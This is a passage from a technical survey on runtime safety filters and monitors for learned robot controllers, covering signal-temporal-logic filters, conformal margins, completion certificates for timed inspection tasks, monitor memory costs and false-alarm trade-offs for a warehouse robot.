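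If a plan exists at one step, one also exists at the next, because the optimiser can drop the command it has just used and continue with the safe strategy. For the warehouse robot, speeds below 0.3 m/s form a persistently safe set, because a robot that stays below that speed always satisfies the rule.

The case study is close to the warehouse rule. A value must stay within 10% of 1, but it may leave this range for up to two seconds if it then stays inside for two seconds. Each decision took about 10 ms with one-second steps, which give a horizon of 4 steps, and 43 to 49 ms with quarter-second steps, which give a horizon of 16. The warehouse rule has a horizon of 125 steps and allows 20 ms per decision. The optimisation problem is NP-hard, so a check written for the particular rule is more practical.

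When the proposed command always pushed the value upwards, the filter let the value stay outside the range for the full two seconds before bringing it back. A filter that changes commands as little as possible will use every allowance in the rule. Such a filter would let the warehouse robot brake at the last possible moment, when a wet floor could cause a violation. Baird and Coogan's guarantee assumes an exact model, and they leave uncertainty to future work.

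Beirami and Islam (2026), in *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, combine a conformal margin with a filter on a learned throttle controller for a simulated F-16. The rule requires the airspeed to stay close to its target during the last seconds of each run. A linear model predicts the next airspeed, and the filter picks a throttle setting that satisfies the rule even at the edge of the margin. They compared it with the controller alone and with a simple limit on how fast the throttle may change. The table gives the number of runs, out of 20, that satisfied the rule:

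| Conditions | Controller alone | Throttle limit | Conformal filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Mild stress | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Moderate stress | 18 | 19 | 20 |
| Strong stress | 12 | 15 | 19 |

The filter clearly helped under strong stress, although the gap between 15 and 19 could be chance. The conformal guarantee does not explain the result, because Beirami and Islam calibrated the margin under normal conditions with δ = 0.30, and the margin covers only the error one step ahead, while the filter looks six steps ahead. With the filter, the aircraft also took 6.3 seconds instead of 2.3 to reach a new target speed.

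### Certificates for repeated timed tasks

Some robots must complete a list of timed tasks, which they would miss if the fallback only stopped them. In *Feedback Completion Certificates for Repeated Dwell Tasks with Time Windows*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) study an inspection robot that must take several measurements at each station. Each measurement lasts a fixed number of consecutive samples and must start within a given time window. A completion certificate guarantees that the robot can still meet every remaining deadline as long as disturbances stay within stated limits.

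The controller has to remember which windows it has served, but this takes little memory. Suppose the windows are [0,6] and [4,10]. A measurement that starts at 5 serves both. If the first useful measurement starts at 8, the robot has missed the earlier window and serves only the later one. So as long as the robot has missed no windows, it cannot have served the later window without also having served the earlier one.

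Sun and colleagues prove this for any list of windows at one station, after removing every window that contains another. The history then reduces to two numbers: how many windows remain, and how long the current measurement has lasted, capped at the required length. If station g has M_g windows and a measurement takes ℓ_g + 1 samples, the number of possible histories is at most

1 + the product over all stations of (M_g + 1)(ℓ_g + 2)

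For two stations with two windows each and two-sample measurements, this gives 82 histories, which fit in 7 bits.

Choosing safe actions takes more memory, because the controller must combine the history with the time and the robot's position. For a simulated quadrotor at one station, Sun and colleagues divided the possible states into 160 regions connected by 344 verified movements. This gave 26,880 combinations of time, region and history, and the robot could guarantee completion from 19,734 of them. Verifying the movements took 623 ms, and computing the whole policy then took 18 ms. A synthetic problem with four task types had 4,602,096 combinations, far above their limit of 45,000 for checking every case.

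Peak memory was about 36.3 MiB for their method and 35.1 MiB for an alternative based on decision diagrams. Both figures include the programming language's interpreter, the input data and a separate audit. Storing one of 344 movements for each of the 26,880 combinations would take only about 30 kB, so the measurements are a poor guide to the size of the policy itself.

In a simulated patrol of two stations, eight of twelve runs started with a certificate. The completion filter kept the certificate in all eight, while a filter that checked only safety kept it in three. The certificate gave advance assurance that the deadlines would be met, but both filters met every deadline in all twelve runs, so the experiment did not show that the certificate made success more likely.

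The method requires the complete list of windows before the robot starts, so it suits scheduled inspections better than the warehouse rule, whose deadlines begin whenever somebody comes near. A robot that patrols indefinitely needs a new certificate for each mission, but it can reuse the same memory if the missions have a maximum size.

### What forecasting adds to memory

A predictor can be much larger than the monitor it serves. In another experiment, Lindemann and colleagues forecast an aircraft's altitude 200 steps ahead with a recurrent network that had two layers of 50 units. Such a network has roughly 41,000 weights. In the table, each number takes 4 bytes, and the last two rows show what happens if the robot also updates its calibration during operation:

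| Stored data | Size | Grows during the run? |
|---|---|---|
| Network weights | about 160 kB | no |
| Network's internal state | 800 bytes | no |
| Forecast of speed and distance for 2.5 s | 1 kB | no |
| Margin C | 4 bytes | no |
| Every new score, one per sample | 5.8 MB per shift | yes |
| Latest 1,000 scores | 4 kB | no |

The weights don't change during a run, so they can be kept in read-only storage. A simpler model takes far less space. Beirami and Islam's linear predictor has four coefficients and one margin, which take 20 bytes in total. A recurrent network's state also has a fixed size, but the network's forecasts may get worse if it runs for days after training on short runs. Restarting it regularly from the last few seconds of samples avoids this.

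The calibration runs can be done off the robot. In *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compute the margin before deployment and only apply it during the run, even for a swarm of drones.

Adding scores during operation lets the margin adapt to changes at the site, but the memory grows unless the robot drops old scores. Keeping only a fixed number of recent scores limits the memory, but may discard scores from rare situations. A method that needs less memory stores only the margin, raising it after each miss and lowering it slightly otherwise.

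All of these updates lack scores for the encounters in which the fallback took over, because nobody finds out what the learned controller would have done. Those are the encounters in which the forecast looked worst. If the robot updates its margin from the remaining encounters alone, the margin can become too small.

### False alarms and missed violations

Even a low error rate adds up over long operation. Suppose a robot has 200 encounters per shift, works 250 shifts a year, and would break the rule in 1% of encounters without a fallback. Two possible settings of the monitor then give:

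| Violations caught | False alarms among safe encounters | Missed violations per year | False alarms per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 25 | 2,475 |
| 99% | 20% | 5 | 9,900 |

With the first setting, only about one alarm in six is real, because safe encounters are so much more common.

The better setting depends on what the fallback does, because a mild fallback makes a cautious threshold more practical. The second setting gives about 40 false alarms per shift. If each one slows the robot for three seconds, the robot loses two minutes of work. If each one triggers an emergency stop that a worker needs two minutes to reset, it loses about 80 minutes, and the warehouse staff will probably turn the monitor off.

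If the sensors and the braking model are accurate, the check based on braking time catches every case in which the learned controller would brake too late, so the robot needs no statistical forecast to meet the braking deadline. The check intervenes only when the controller has left braking to the last moment. Forecasts are more useful for people still more than 1.5 m away, because they let the robot slow down gradually. They cannot anticipate someone hidden behind a shelf, so the robot still needs its speed limit in the empty aisle.
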